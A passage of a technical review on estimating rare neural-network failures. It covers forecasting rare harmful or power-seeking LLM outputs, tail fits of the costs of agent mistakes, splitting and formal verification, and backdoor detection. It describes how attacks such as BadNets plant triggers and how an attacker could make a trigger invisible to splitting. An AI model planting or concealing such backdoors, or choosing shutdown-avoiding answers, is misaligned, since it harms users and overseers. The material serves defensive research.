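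To test the method, they had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer or a keyword from it. They computed these probabilities directly, without sampling responses. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on up to 90,000 others. For forecasts of the chance of any harmful output, they compared against up to 500,000 queries redrawn from the same pool. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which amounts to extending the straight line on the −Φ⁻¹ scale.

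| Quantity forecast | Queries tested | Average error, exponential tail | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a set elicitation probability | 100 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Fraction of queries above a set elicitation probability | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

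The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The middle rows correspond most closely to p(γ) at a fixed threshold. In those rows, the exponential tail was wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7, and the normal distribution by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The normal fit did worse with more data. This may be partly because Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the fraction was below one over the number of queries tested, so larger test sets left only rarer events to predict.

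Averaging the exponential-tail forecasts over many test sets reduced their error from a factor of about 6 to about 2.4. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore came from chance variation in the ten highest scores. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was well above a factor of ten, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. Forecasts from the exponential tail were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. This difference matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

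Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure, sampling 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained a relevant keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. In a third setting, they gave a model different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the fraction of prompts that led it to choose the misaligned answer were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts using the normal distribution.

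In all these tests, the test queries and the later queries came from the same distribution, and the later set was at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this. They acknowledge that the test set may be too small to show the true tail, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

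In the constructed example, a test set of 1,000 inputs is too small in this sense. The ten highest scores would typically lie near −7, where the slope is about 3. An exponential tail with that slope gives about 10⁻¹² at 0, which is about 500,000 times lower than the true 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is much closer than the normal distribution's 10⁻²³, but only because the formula overestimates the common inputs.

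### Two tails that fit the same sample

A fit can also be ambiguous without any hidden region. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, December 2026) analysed 25,400 sessions in which AI agents wrote code at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, and estimated what the agents' mistakes cost in each session. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total cost, and the costliest 1% for 20%.

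A Pareto distribution and a Pareto distribution with a cutoff fitted the costs best, while an exponential distribution fitted much worse. The version with a cutoff behaves much like the plain Pareto up to some cost, then falls off faster. With 10,000 times as many sessions, or about 250 million, the most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 with the cutoff and about $760,000 without it.

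The two forecasts differ by a factor of 76, although neither model obviously describes the data badly. Only sessions with costs near or beyond the cutoff can distinguish them, and a sample contains few of those, if any. A confidence interval from one model would leave out this uncertainty, because it is calculated by assuming one form for the tail. For a company deciding how much authority to give its agents, the forecast is the whole range from $10,000 to $760,000, until more data or some knowledge of the agents narrows it. For example, if the agents can't spend more than $5,000 or damage anything worth more than that, their permissions set a cutoff.

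### When extrapolation is defensible

How far the curve is extended matters most. Extending a curve from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ relies on the formula for one factor of ten, while extending it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ relies on the formula for six. The results of Jones and colleagues support extensions of up to about three factors of ten for the kind of queries they tested, if an error of a factor of ten is acceptable.

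It also helps to have a reason to expect a particular tail. If the noise is Gaussian and the score is nearly linear all the way to the threshold, the straight line on the −Φ⁻¹ scale follows mathematically. A good fit in the middle of the distribution is a much weaker reason to expect that tail, as Breitung's half-normal, half-Pareto example shows.

Analysts can test a formula by fitting it to a small part of the sample and forecasting the rest. They should choose the score's scale and the number of points to fit before they see the result, since with enough choices some version will always fit. They should also try more than one plausible tail and report how much the forecasts differ. But the test supports the formula only over the range the data cover. In the two-region example, a normal distribution fitted to probabilities above 10⁻³ would predict those down to 3 × 10⁻⁵ almost perfectly,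 then fail completely before reaching 10⁻⁷.

It is worth examining the highest-scoring inputs before extending the curve. If they all come close to failing in the same way, a forecast for that kind of failure is reasonable. The forecast doesn't cover other kinds of failure, because a formula fitted to common inputs contains no information about regions the sample never reached.

Direct sampling is usually the better choice where it is feasible. If a splitting curve stops at 10⁻⁶, an analyst can continue the run from its saved particles, which tests the score on actual inputs at each new level. Importance sampling can sometimes serve the same purpose for language models. Angell and colleagues sample from unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful responses more often, and reweight the results. They can estimate harmful-output probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

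Dorman and colleagues suggest using rare-event sampling to measure the probabilities accurately for a small number of prompts, then extrapolating to the much larger number that a deployed model will receive. Accurate measurements would make the ten highest scores less noisy, but the forecast would still depend on which prompts were in the test set.

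## Verifying classifiers and collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification checks whether a network has any counterexample, meaning an allowed input for which it breaks a stated property. For the noisy 7, the property might be that the network still answers "7", and a counterexample would be any image within the allowed noise that it misreads. A network fails verification whether it misreads half of all noisy images or one in 10⁵⁰. Splitting estimates how common counterexamples are, so it can distinguish these two cases.

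Many verifiers work by bounding the score over whole ranges of inputs at once. Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

$$S(x) = \max(0, x) - x - 0.6.$$

The term max(0, x) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of neural networks. Over the full range, max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 1, so the score lies between −1.6 and 1.4. A counterexample is an input with a score above 0, so these bounds don't show whether one exists. The verifier therefore splits the range into pieces and bounds the score on each, a procedure called branch and bound. On the pieces from −0.5 to 0, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the upper bound is −0.1, so they contain no counterexamples. From −1 to −0.75 the score is at least 0.15, so every input there is a counterexample and the search can stop.

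The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting the range of each of 784 pixels in half once gives about 10²³⁶ pieces. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds and choose their cuts carefully, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a network that has a counterexample, and complete if it certifies every network that has none. Bounding without cutting is sound but incomplete. If the constant in the toy score were 1.2 instead of 0.6, no input would fail, but the bounds over the full range would still include positive scores. An attack that searches for counterexamples and certifies the network if it finds none is complete but not sound. Splitting is likewise complete but not sound if used this way. A counterexample it finds is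 conclusive because anyone can check it by running the network on that input, but a run that finds none may have missed some.

### Measuring how often a property fails

Webb and colleagues were the first to use splitting for this kind of verification. On their collision network, splitting found the eight violations that crude Monte Carlo had missed. A typical splitting run, with 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per level, took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for 10¹⁰ crude Monte Carlo samples. Over 30 runs, the estimates varied so little that the error bars were barely visible.

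Both methods agreed with the formal verifier on the 328 properties that can never fail, returning zero for each. Any sampling method would do the same, because these properties have no counterexamples to find. The real test was the 172 properties that can fail. The verifier could show only that each has a counterexample, while splitting could distinguish failures common enough to matter from failures too rare to appear in ten billion samples.

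The collision network has only 40 units in its first layer and 19 in a later one. Webb and colleagues also tested image classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units. On these, crude Monte Carlo took about twenty minutes per estimate, while splitting took a few minutes. Their largest network, with two million parameters, sorts small colour photographs into 100 classes. For this network they used only 300 particles, the most that fitted in the graphics processor's memory. Even with ideal refreshing, the variance formula for adaptive levels gives a relative standard error of about 42% at a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is accurate enough to find the order of magnitude. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes, and the results agreed with crude Monte Carlo where failures were common enough to compare.

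Webb and colleagues then used the method to track a digit classifier's failure probabilities during training. They trained the classifier normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 100 with a technique by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. This technique computes an outer bound on the network's possible outputs for a slightly changed image and trains the network against the worst case within that bound. Over the first 50 epochs of this second stage, they raised the allowed change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At intervals, they estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images under random noise of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per pixel.

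The network was mostly robust to noise of 0.1 before the special training began. Robustness to noise of 0.2 improved during training, but robustness to noise of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 epochs. Formal verification could easily miss such a decline because it gives the same result for an image with a few counterexamples as for an image with many.

Wong and Kolter's bound can also certify individual images, so the researchers could compare it directly with splitting. The true share of robust images lies between the two methods' results. The bound is sound but incomplete, so it certifies at most that share, while splitting returns zero for at least that share because it never finds a counterexample for a robust image. Computing the certificates took so much memory that the researchers couldn't do it at all for noise of 0.2 or 0.3, or before epoch 32 for noise of 0.1, although the network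 had only four layers, two of them convolutional.

### A pass-or-fail test

Sometimes the user needs a decision more than a number. Tit and colleagues turned the last-particle algorithm into a test of whether the failure probability p is below a critical probability p_c. The user chooses p_c, the number of particles N and an error rate α, the largest acceptable chance of passing a network whose failure probability is p_c or more. The test then works as follows:

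1. From p_c, N and α, calculate a limit m on the number of replacements.
2. Draw N inputs from the input model.
3. Replace the lowest-scoring particle, as in the last-particle algorithm, and repeat.
4. If the lowest score rises above 0 before the limit is reached, stop. The network fails, and the run gives an estimate of p along with actual counterexamples.
5. If the m-th level is still below 0, stop. The network passes.

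With ideal refreshing, the number of replacements K that a run needs to clear the threshold has a Poisson distribution with mean N log(1/p). The network passes if K is at least m, so

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(K \ge m) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}, \qquad \lambda = N\log(1/p).$$

(The paper gives this probability as an integral, but misprints $t^{m-1}$ as $t^m$.) A larger p makes a pass less likely, so an unacceptable network is most likely to pass when p = p_c. The limit m is the smallest number that keeps this chance at or below α.

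With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01, a network whose failure probability is exactly p_c has λ = 2 log(10¹⁰) = 46.05. A Poisson variable with this mean has a 1.01% chance of reaching 63, which is just above α, and a 0.71% chance of reaching 64, so the limit is m = 64. At 40 moves per replacement, the test takes at most about 2,560 network calls. Crude Monte Carlo would need 46 billion samples without a failure to support the same conclusion.

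Two particles are far too few to estimate p well. At p = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard deviation of K is 6.8, and each replacement halves the running estimate, so a typical error is a factor of about 2^6.8, or 110, in either direction. But the limit on replacements allows for this noise. For two particles it is 64 replacements, by which point the running estimate has fallen to 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, nearly two billion times below p_c. With 20 particles, the limit is 512 replacements, and the running estimate there is 4 × 10⁻¹², only about 25 times below p_c.

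The two-particle test has a larger safety margin, so it is less likely to pass networks whose failure probability is slightly below p_c. The table gives the probability of passing, calculated from the formula.

| True failure probability | N = 2, m = 64 | N = 20, m = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.003% | under 0.0001% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 4% | 41% |
| 10⁻¹² | 13% | 96% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 54% | over 99.9% |
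| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A network with p = 10⁻¹² meets the requirement but fails the two-particle test 87% of the time. Tit and colleagues don't regard this as a serious error, because the network does have counterexamples and the test has found one. If most networks either have a failure probability far above p_c or have no counterexamples at all, the extra particles improve the test little and take eight times as many calls.

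Lowering p_c takes few extra calls. With N = 2 and α = 0.01, lowering it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ raises the limit only from 64 to 167 replacements.

### Comparing the test with formal tools

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses 45 small networks in place of a two-gigabyte lookup table of steering advice. Tit and colleagues checked five properties of each network, 225 cases in all, with N = 2, p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰ and 40 moves per replacement. They compared the results with those of ERAN, a formal verification tool, run in a complete mode with a limit of 600 seconds per case.

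| | ERAN certifies | ERAN finds the property false | ERAN undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting test: pass | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Splitting test: fail | 0 | 103 | 4 |

The zero in the table follows from completeness. Of the six cases that ERAN left undecided, the test found counterexamples in four, which settles them as failures, but the two that passed remain undecided. The test was also faster on average for four of the five properties.

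Tit and colleagues attribute the nine wrong passes to a critical probability that was still too high, meaning that the counterexamples were rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰. This is possible but strange for networks with five inputs. If the inputs are uniform, a cube with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ has sides 10⁻¹⁰ times as long as the input range, which is finer than single-precision numbers can represent over most of that range. Random error is also unlikely, because the decisions were identical in ten repeated runs. The remaining explanation is that particles consistently failed to reach the counterexamples. With only two particles, each replacement is a copy of the other particle, so after the first step both descend from a single starting point.

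On handwritten digits, the researchers compared their method with DeepPoly, a faster verifier that is sound but incomplete. They used four networks, uniform noise of up to ε per pixel and p_c = 10⁻³⁵.

| Noise per pixel, ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Passed by splitting | Time, DeepPoly | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.04 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.03 s |
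| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.00 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 0.96 s |

The share of truly robust images lies between the two percentages, which are very far apart at ε = 0.1. DeepPoly gets slower as the noise grows because it has to bound the network's outputs over a larger set of images. The splitting test gets slightly faster because more images fail and their runs stop early.

Part of the gap comes from DeepPoly rejecting robust images, but part may come from images whose classification an attacker could easily change but random noise practically never does. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 weights that look like random Gaussian numbers. An attacker who moves every pixel by the full ε in the worst direction shifts the score by about 39 times the standard deviation that random noise produces. If the clean image's score is 20 standard deviations below the threshold, the attacker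 succeeds, but the failure probability under random noise is far below 10⁻³⁵, so the image will almost certainly pass.

The test also runs on networks much too large for these formal tools. Tit and colleagues applied it to ResNet50 and MobileNet, two standard classifiers of full-size photographs, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵, 20 moves per replacement and 100 correctly classified images for each network. At ε = 0.02, 81% of the images passed for ResNet50 and 71% for MobileNet. At ε = 0.06, 59% and 50% passed. On average, each image took 1,000 to 1,600 network calls and 14 to 34 seconds. With that many calls, crude Monte Carlo couldn't rule out a failure probability of one in a thousand with 99% confidence.

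### How much a pass guarantees

A pass doesn't show that counterexamples are absent. In reply, Tit and colleagues present the test as a substitute for certification, with a lack of soundness that the user can control. A network with p at or above p_c passes with a probability of at most α, and lowering p_c leaves fewer flawed networks below it. They also derive a bound for a whole population of networks. If a fraction q of them have counterexamples rarer than p_c, the chance that the test wrongly certifies a network drawn from the population is at most

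$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q.$$

With α = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is about 11%. The user chooses α, but q depends on the networks and is usually unknown. Whether failures with a probability of 10⁻³⁵ matter depends on the use. A manufacturer worried about sensor noise can ignore them, but someone worried about attackers can't.

A more serious weakness of the error rate α is that its derivation assumes ideal refreshing. However, a theorem shows that if the proposal can jump from any input to any other with a density above some fixed minimum, the distribution of the levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as the number of moves t grows. The error formula therefore holds for large t.

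But the theorem doesn't guarantee that 20 or 40 moves are enough. The convergence rate derived from occasional jumps to anywhere in the input space is very slow when few inputs lie above the level, because most of these jumps land below it and the algorithm rejects them. If only one input in 10¹⁰ lies above the level, a guarantee based on these jumps alone could require around 10¹⁰ moves or more, as many as crude Monte Carlo. Small steps may well mix the particles much sooner, but that depends on the network.

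The test agreed with ERAN in 210 of the 219 cases that ERAN decided, which is somewhat reassuring. In the other nine, the test wrongly passed a property that was false, an error rate of 8% over the 112 cases with false properties. For large image classifiers there is no formal answer to compare with, and the same researchers' later experiments give reason for caution. On ResNet18, black-box splitting returned an estimate of zero where gradient-based moves found failures.

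A pass is good evidence only that the chosen search found no failures, and α is the test's error rate only if the particles mix well. A user can repeat the test with more moves and more particles, and run an ordinary adversarial attack on every image that passes. If the attack finds a counterexample, a new splitting run started near it can show whether the failures around it are common enough to matter, but that run no longer gives an unbiased estimate of p.

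### Proving bounds on the probability

Some verifiers can prove lower and upper bounds on the probability of a counterexample. Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds are certain to contain the true value. In the toy example, suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1. The piece from −1 to −0.75 has probability 0.125 and consists entirely of failures, and the three safe pieces have a total probability of 0.75, so the failure probability is between 0.125 and 0.25. Two more cuts narrow this to between 0.1875 and 0.21875, and the true value is 0.2.

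Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply this idea to real networks with a method called PV. It always cuts the undecided boxes with the highest probability, since resolving those improves the bounds most. The researchers prove that the method is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. (They don't account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.) For one property of three ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, they obtained these bounds on the share of inputs that violate it:

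| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact shares come from another verifier, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours on more powerful hardware. Crude Monte Carlo is far quicker at these probabilities. With 10,000 samples, it gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.5 percentage points wide for network 4,3. That is narrower than the proven bounds after an hour, but only the proven bounds are certain to contain the exact share.

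The number of inputs limits PV more than anything else. In tests on census data with a network of ten units, it solved problems with up to seven inputs in under half an hour each, but couldn't solve the one with eight within an hour. Computing the exact share of failing inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. That is generally thought to be much harder than deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

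Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose better cuts by sampling inputs near the border between safe and unsafe outputs and fitting a regression tree to them. The cuts then follow the border and leave large boxes on either side. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, their upper and lower bounds were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart after at most six and a half minutes on a graphics processor. On nine-input networks that control a rocket landing, the gap ranged from 8 to 65 points. They acknowledge that, in the worst case, the method still performs poorly when the input has many dimensions. They also stopped cutting a box once its probability fell below 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu and 10⁻³ for the rocket, so the experiments were not aimed at very rare failures.

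Dividing up the input space is impractical for images, but the problem can also be split by whether each ReLU is off, with output 0, or on, passing its input through unchanged. The toy network has one ReLU. When it is on, the score is always −0.6, and when it is off, the score is −x − 0.6, which is positive for x below −0.6. Splitting the problem into these two cases gives the exact failure probability of 0.2 in one step. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this approach to larger networks. In each case, it bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input and calculates the probability that each function is positive. Many ReLUs stay on or stay off for every input within the noise, so they need no splitting.

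This works on much larger networks than PV can handle. Wang and Tsiotras tested fully connected classifiers with up to ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, using 30 images per network and a limit of two minutes per image. On the largest network, their method reached a decision for 57% of the handwritten digits, compared with 7% for PV. On a network of the same size for small colour photographs, it decided every case, while PV decided 43%. Convolutional networks were harder, and the better of their two versions decided 33% of cases on a network with four convolutional layers of 32 channels. PV did better on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, deciding 92% of cases compared with 48% for their method.

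All these tests checked whether the network gives the right answer with a probability of at least 95%, which allows a failure probability of up to 5%, far above 10⁻⁹. Although the theory allows proven bounds, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probability of each case from 100,000 random samples to save time, so their certificates are statistical too. The confidence was above 99.99% in nearly all cases. Crude Monte Carlo can easily match this for a robust network, because 180 random inputs without a failure rule out a failure probability of 5% or more with the same confidence. The method's advantage over crude Monte Carlo would come from computing the probabilities of the cases exactly, or from using it at much lower failure probabilities, and these experiments did neither.

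For now, the choice between provable bounds and splitting depends mainly on the size of the network and of p. Provable bounds are practical for networks with a few inputs and failure rates of around a percent. A verifier can sometimes prove that the score never exceeds 0 in the allowed range, which no amount of sampling can do. Splitting is most useful when verifiers can't handle the network and failures are too rare for crude Monte Carlo.

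### Sampling from the most likely failures

Verification tools can also help design an importance-sampling distribution. With Gaussian inputs, the most likely failure is the failing input nearest the mean, with distance measured relative to the spread of the noise. Bai and colleagues find this point exactly and centre the sampling distribution on it.

For the linear classifier with its boundary six standard deviations away, the nearest failure lies on the boundary, in the direction perpendicular to it. Half the samples drawn around that point are failures, and about 700 samples estimate the probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%. Splitting needs more than a million network calls for the same accuracy. The number of pixels doesn't matter here because the sampling distribution is shifted from the input model in only one direction, and the other 783 directions cancel out of the importance weights.

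A single centre is enough if all the failures lie beyond the flat surface through the nearest failure, perpendicular to the line from the mean. Otherwise, samples may rarely reach some of the failures, and the few that do will carry enormous weights. Bai and colleagues therefore find the nearest failure, exclude everything beyond its flat surface, and search the remaining inputs for the next nearest. They repeat this until no failures are left, then sample from a mixture of Gaussians with one centred on each point found. For the noisy 7, the search might first find an image that the network misreads as a 1, and then a more distant one that it misreads as a 9.

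Each search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0 or 1 variable can represent whether each ReLU is off or on, and similar encodings handle pooling layers, convolutions and the decision trees of a random forest. The researchers prove that the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows more slowly than exponentially as γ rises, unlike with crude Monte Carlo.

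The searches are the difficult step. Finding the nearest failure is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, so the method has the same limits as formal verification on large networks. A standard adversarial attack could find an approximate nearest failure in a larger network, but it would not guarantee that this failure was the nearest or that no others mattered.

A later paper from the same group, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argues that finding every point is often unnecessary. If the nearest failure region is five standard deviations away and another is six away in a different direction, the second adds only about 0.3% to the failure probability. Leaving it out makes the theoretical variance very large, but a run of realistic size will almost certainly draw no samples there, and its estimate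 will be about 0.3% too low.

That reasoning works when the less likely regions are few. A thousand separate regions at six standard deviations would together contribute more than three times as much as the nearest region, so an estimate based on the nearest alone would be about four times too low. The paper warns of this kind of underestimation and recommends the older approach of including every point whenever the search is feasible.

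## Finding backdoors and setting detection thresholds

A backdoor is a failure that an attacker plants in a network. *Neural Cleanse*, an early defence, defines it as a hidden pattern trained into a network that causes unexpected behaviour only when an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except a stop sign with a certain sticker on it. Accuracy tests on ordinary images won't reveal the backdoor, because none of those images has the sticker.

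Attackers often plant backdoors through the training data. In the BadNets attack, the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and labels them all as one target class. SIG overlays a faint signal on the whole image and can work without false labels. WaNet warps the image slightly. In a digit experiment shown in Furon (2024, *Security of AI/ML*), the attacker added a faint brightness ramp to 40% of the training images of one digit, the target. The network still classified more than 97% of clean images correctly. When the attacker added the ramp at double strength to other digits, the network classified 86% to 99% of them as the target digit, depending on the target.

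### Why a trigger is a rare event

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues) describes an attacker who changes a function's behavior on a trigger but leaves it the same almost everywhere else. Setting off the backdoor with a random input is therefore a rare event.

Suppose the trigger is a bright 3 × 3 patch in one corner, and the pixels of a random image are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. All nine pixels of the patch exceed 0.9 with probability 10⁻⁹. But at least three of them exceed 0.9 in about 5% of images, and at least six do in about 6 images in 100,000. If the network's output for the target class rises as more of the patch's pixels become bright, splitting can reach the full trigger by way of these partially bright patches.

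An attacker who controls the network could remove this path by making the network ignore the patch until all nine pixels are bright. Eight bright pixels would then raise the output no more than none would. The particles would move towards other features that raise the output, and the run would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

### How REStore searches for a trigger

In *REStore*, Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024) used the last-particle algorithm to find backdoors, and they believe they were the first to treat backdoors as rare events. Their defender has a small set of clean, labelled images. The defender can send inputs to a suspicious network and see its outputs, but can't see its weights, architecture or training data.

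For each class, the method estimates how likely a random input is to push the network's output for that class above a threshold. This output makes a good score because it can reveal a backdoor. In the backdoored digit classifiers that Le Roux and colleagues studied, the logits had a similar range for every class on clean images, but adding the trigger raised the target class's logit well above that range.

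The defender chooses the distribution of the random inputs to make the search easy, so it needn't resemble the images that users will send. The estimated probability therefore doesn't show how often the backdoor would go off in use. The method works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs and run the last-particle algorithm with the output for one class as the score.
2. Repeat this for the other classes, and look for a class that stands out.
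3. Work out what the high-scoring inputs for that class have in common, and use it to estimate the trigger.
4. When the network is in use, check each incoming image for the estimated trigger and remove it before classification.

Le Roux and colleagues plotted the estimated probability against the threshold for clean networks and for networks with a backdoor in class 3. They concluded that runs on a backdoored class produce suspiciously strong patterns, which should alert a defender. The curve alone can't prove that there is a backdoor, because high outputs can also come from a random input that happens to resemble the class or from an adversarial perturbation that works on only one image. A more direct test is to put the recovered pattern on other images and count how many the network assigns to the suspected class.

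If the defender sees only the top label, the score for a single input is either 0 or 1, so splitting has no intermediate levels. The defender can get a finer score by applying the same pattern to many images and counting how many change to the target class. With 100 images, this score has 101 possible values.

### What REStore recovered

Le Roux and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (CASIA-WebFace). They used two search set-ups, called PI and FI, and stamped or blended the recovered patterns onto test images. The table uses results that Furon reproduces and gives the share of images that the better of the two patterns sent to the target class.

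| Dataset and network | Attack | Logits | Probabilities | Top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | BadNets | 100% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| | SIG | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| | WaNet | 30.9% | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 100% | 100% | 94.8% |
| | SIG | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | WaNet | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 72.8% | 65.7% | 63.0% |
| | SIG | 55.7% | 51.5% | 41.0% |
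| | WaNet | 21.4% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| CASIA-WebFace, ResNet-50 | BadNets | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| | SIG | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| | WaNet | 38.8% | 50.3% | 41.5% |

The type of access mattered less than the attack and the dataset. The method recovered working BadNets triggers on all three datasets with access to only the top label, but it failed completely against SIG on faces, even with full logits.

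WaNet was difficult because the search adds patterns to images but doesn't warp them. The recovered patterns sometimes set off the backdoor, but Le Roux and colleagues couldn't say whether they resembled the real trigger. The BadNets reconstructions had the right position and colour.

A third set-up, PG, raised the success rate for WaNet on CIFAR-10 to 51–58%, but cut it to 17–24% for BadNets. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would therefore have to try several set-ups, which is possible because they can measure each pattern's success on clean images without knowing the real trigger.

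A strong enough pattern can fool a clean network too, so these success rates should be compared with a baseline. On CIFAR-10, patterns recovered for the backdoored class succeeded two to three times as often as patterns recovered for other classes. The gap was larger on faces for BadNets and WaNet, but that comparison covered only the first ten identities. Each class needs its own run, so checking every identity in a large face-recognition system would take much longer than checking ten digits.

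Removing the trigger from incoming images worked well on MNIST with all three types of access, and REStore did better against SIG and WaNet on that dataset than the defences it was compared with. On CIFAR-10, it neutralised BadNets when the defender could see logits or probabilities, but the results with only the top label were disappointing. This is surprising, because the pattern recovered from top labels set off the backdoor almost as often as the one recovered from probabilities (63% and 66%). A pattern may set off a backdoor without matching the trigger closely enough to remove it from an image.

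Le Roux and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. One planted a backdoor in every class of a CIFAR-10 network, and another disguised the network's logits. The recovered patterns succeeded 94% and 82% of the time, respectively, more often than for the ordinary BadNets attack. But if every class has a backdoor, none stands out, so the defender has to judge the patterns by their success rates instead of comparing classes. Recovery was harder when the attacker kept all the training labels correct. With logits on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 53% for BadNets and 34% for SIG.

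*Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence* (Kallas, 2025) reports an average true positive rate above 95% and an average false positive rate below 3%, with a running time of about 50 seconds per model. Results vary widely between attacks. If these rates apply to whole models, a defender who screens 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor, could get up to 30 false alarms.

Furon considers detecting fixed triggers in a fixed place a solved problem, and expects newer attacks to use subtler triggers that adapt to the data. But REStore can't yet detect every fixed trigger, as its results for SIG on faces show.

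### Searching through triggers directly

In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who must check a network from an untrusted supplier before using it in a safety-critical system. Like REStore's defender, the developer has a few clean images and can only run the network. But their method searches through possible triggers instead of random inputs. The developer starts with a general template, such as a patch, a blended pattern, a colour filter or a warp, and the search adjusts its details.

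The method tests each candidate trigger on a small batch of clean images. Popovic and colleagues score the trigger with a continuous version of the attack success rate. The original rate is the share of images that the trigger makes the network assign to the target class. It often stays the same from one candidate to the next, because a small improvement in the trigger rarely changes any image's predicted label. The continuous version had a correlation of 0.9998 with the original.

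The search uses simulated annealing. At each step it makes a small random change to the trigger, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels, and keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from triggers that no small change can improve. It does this less often as the search goes on. Most attacks need a success rate above 95%, so a trigger that reaches this level is strong evidence of a backdoor. Popovic and colleagues count such a trigger as a vulnerability even if nobody planted it.

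They report almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, networks and datasets. The method can also find backdoors that affect only one source class, or that send each class to a different target, whereas REStore's main tests covered only triggers that send every class to the same target. Searching through warps directly should also help with attacks like WaNet. But the developer has to think of the right template, so the search could miss an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

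Like splitting, simulated annealing makes small random changes without using gradients, and its gradual tightening resembles the smooth levels that Tit and colleagues used. But annealing follows one candidate and returns the best trigger it finds, while splitting keeps a population and estimates a probability. Splitting could use the same score by drawing random triggers from a template and estimating what share of them succeed more than 95% of the time. Comparing that share with the one for a network known to be clean would show whether working triggers are unusually common. A developer who only wants to know whether a working trigger exists doesn't need this estimate.

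*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cleans each incoming image without first searching for the trigger. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. REStore does not need this second network. Le Roux and colleagues say that their simpler method approaches the performance of more complex defences.

### Thresholds for very rare false alarms

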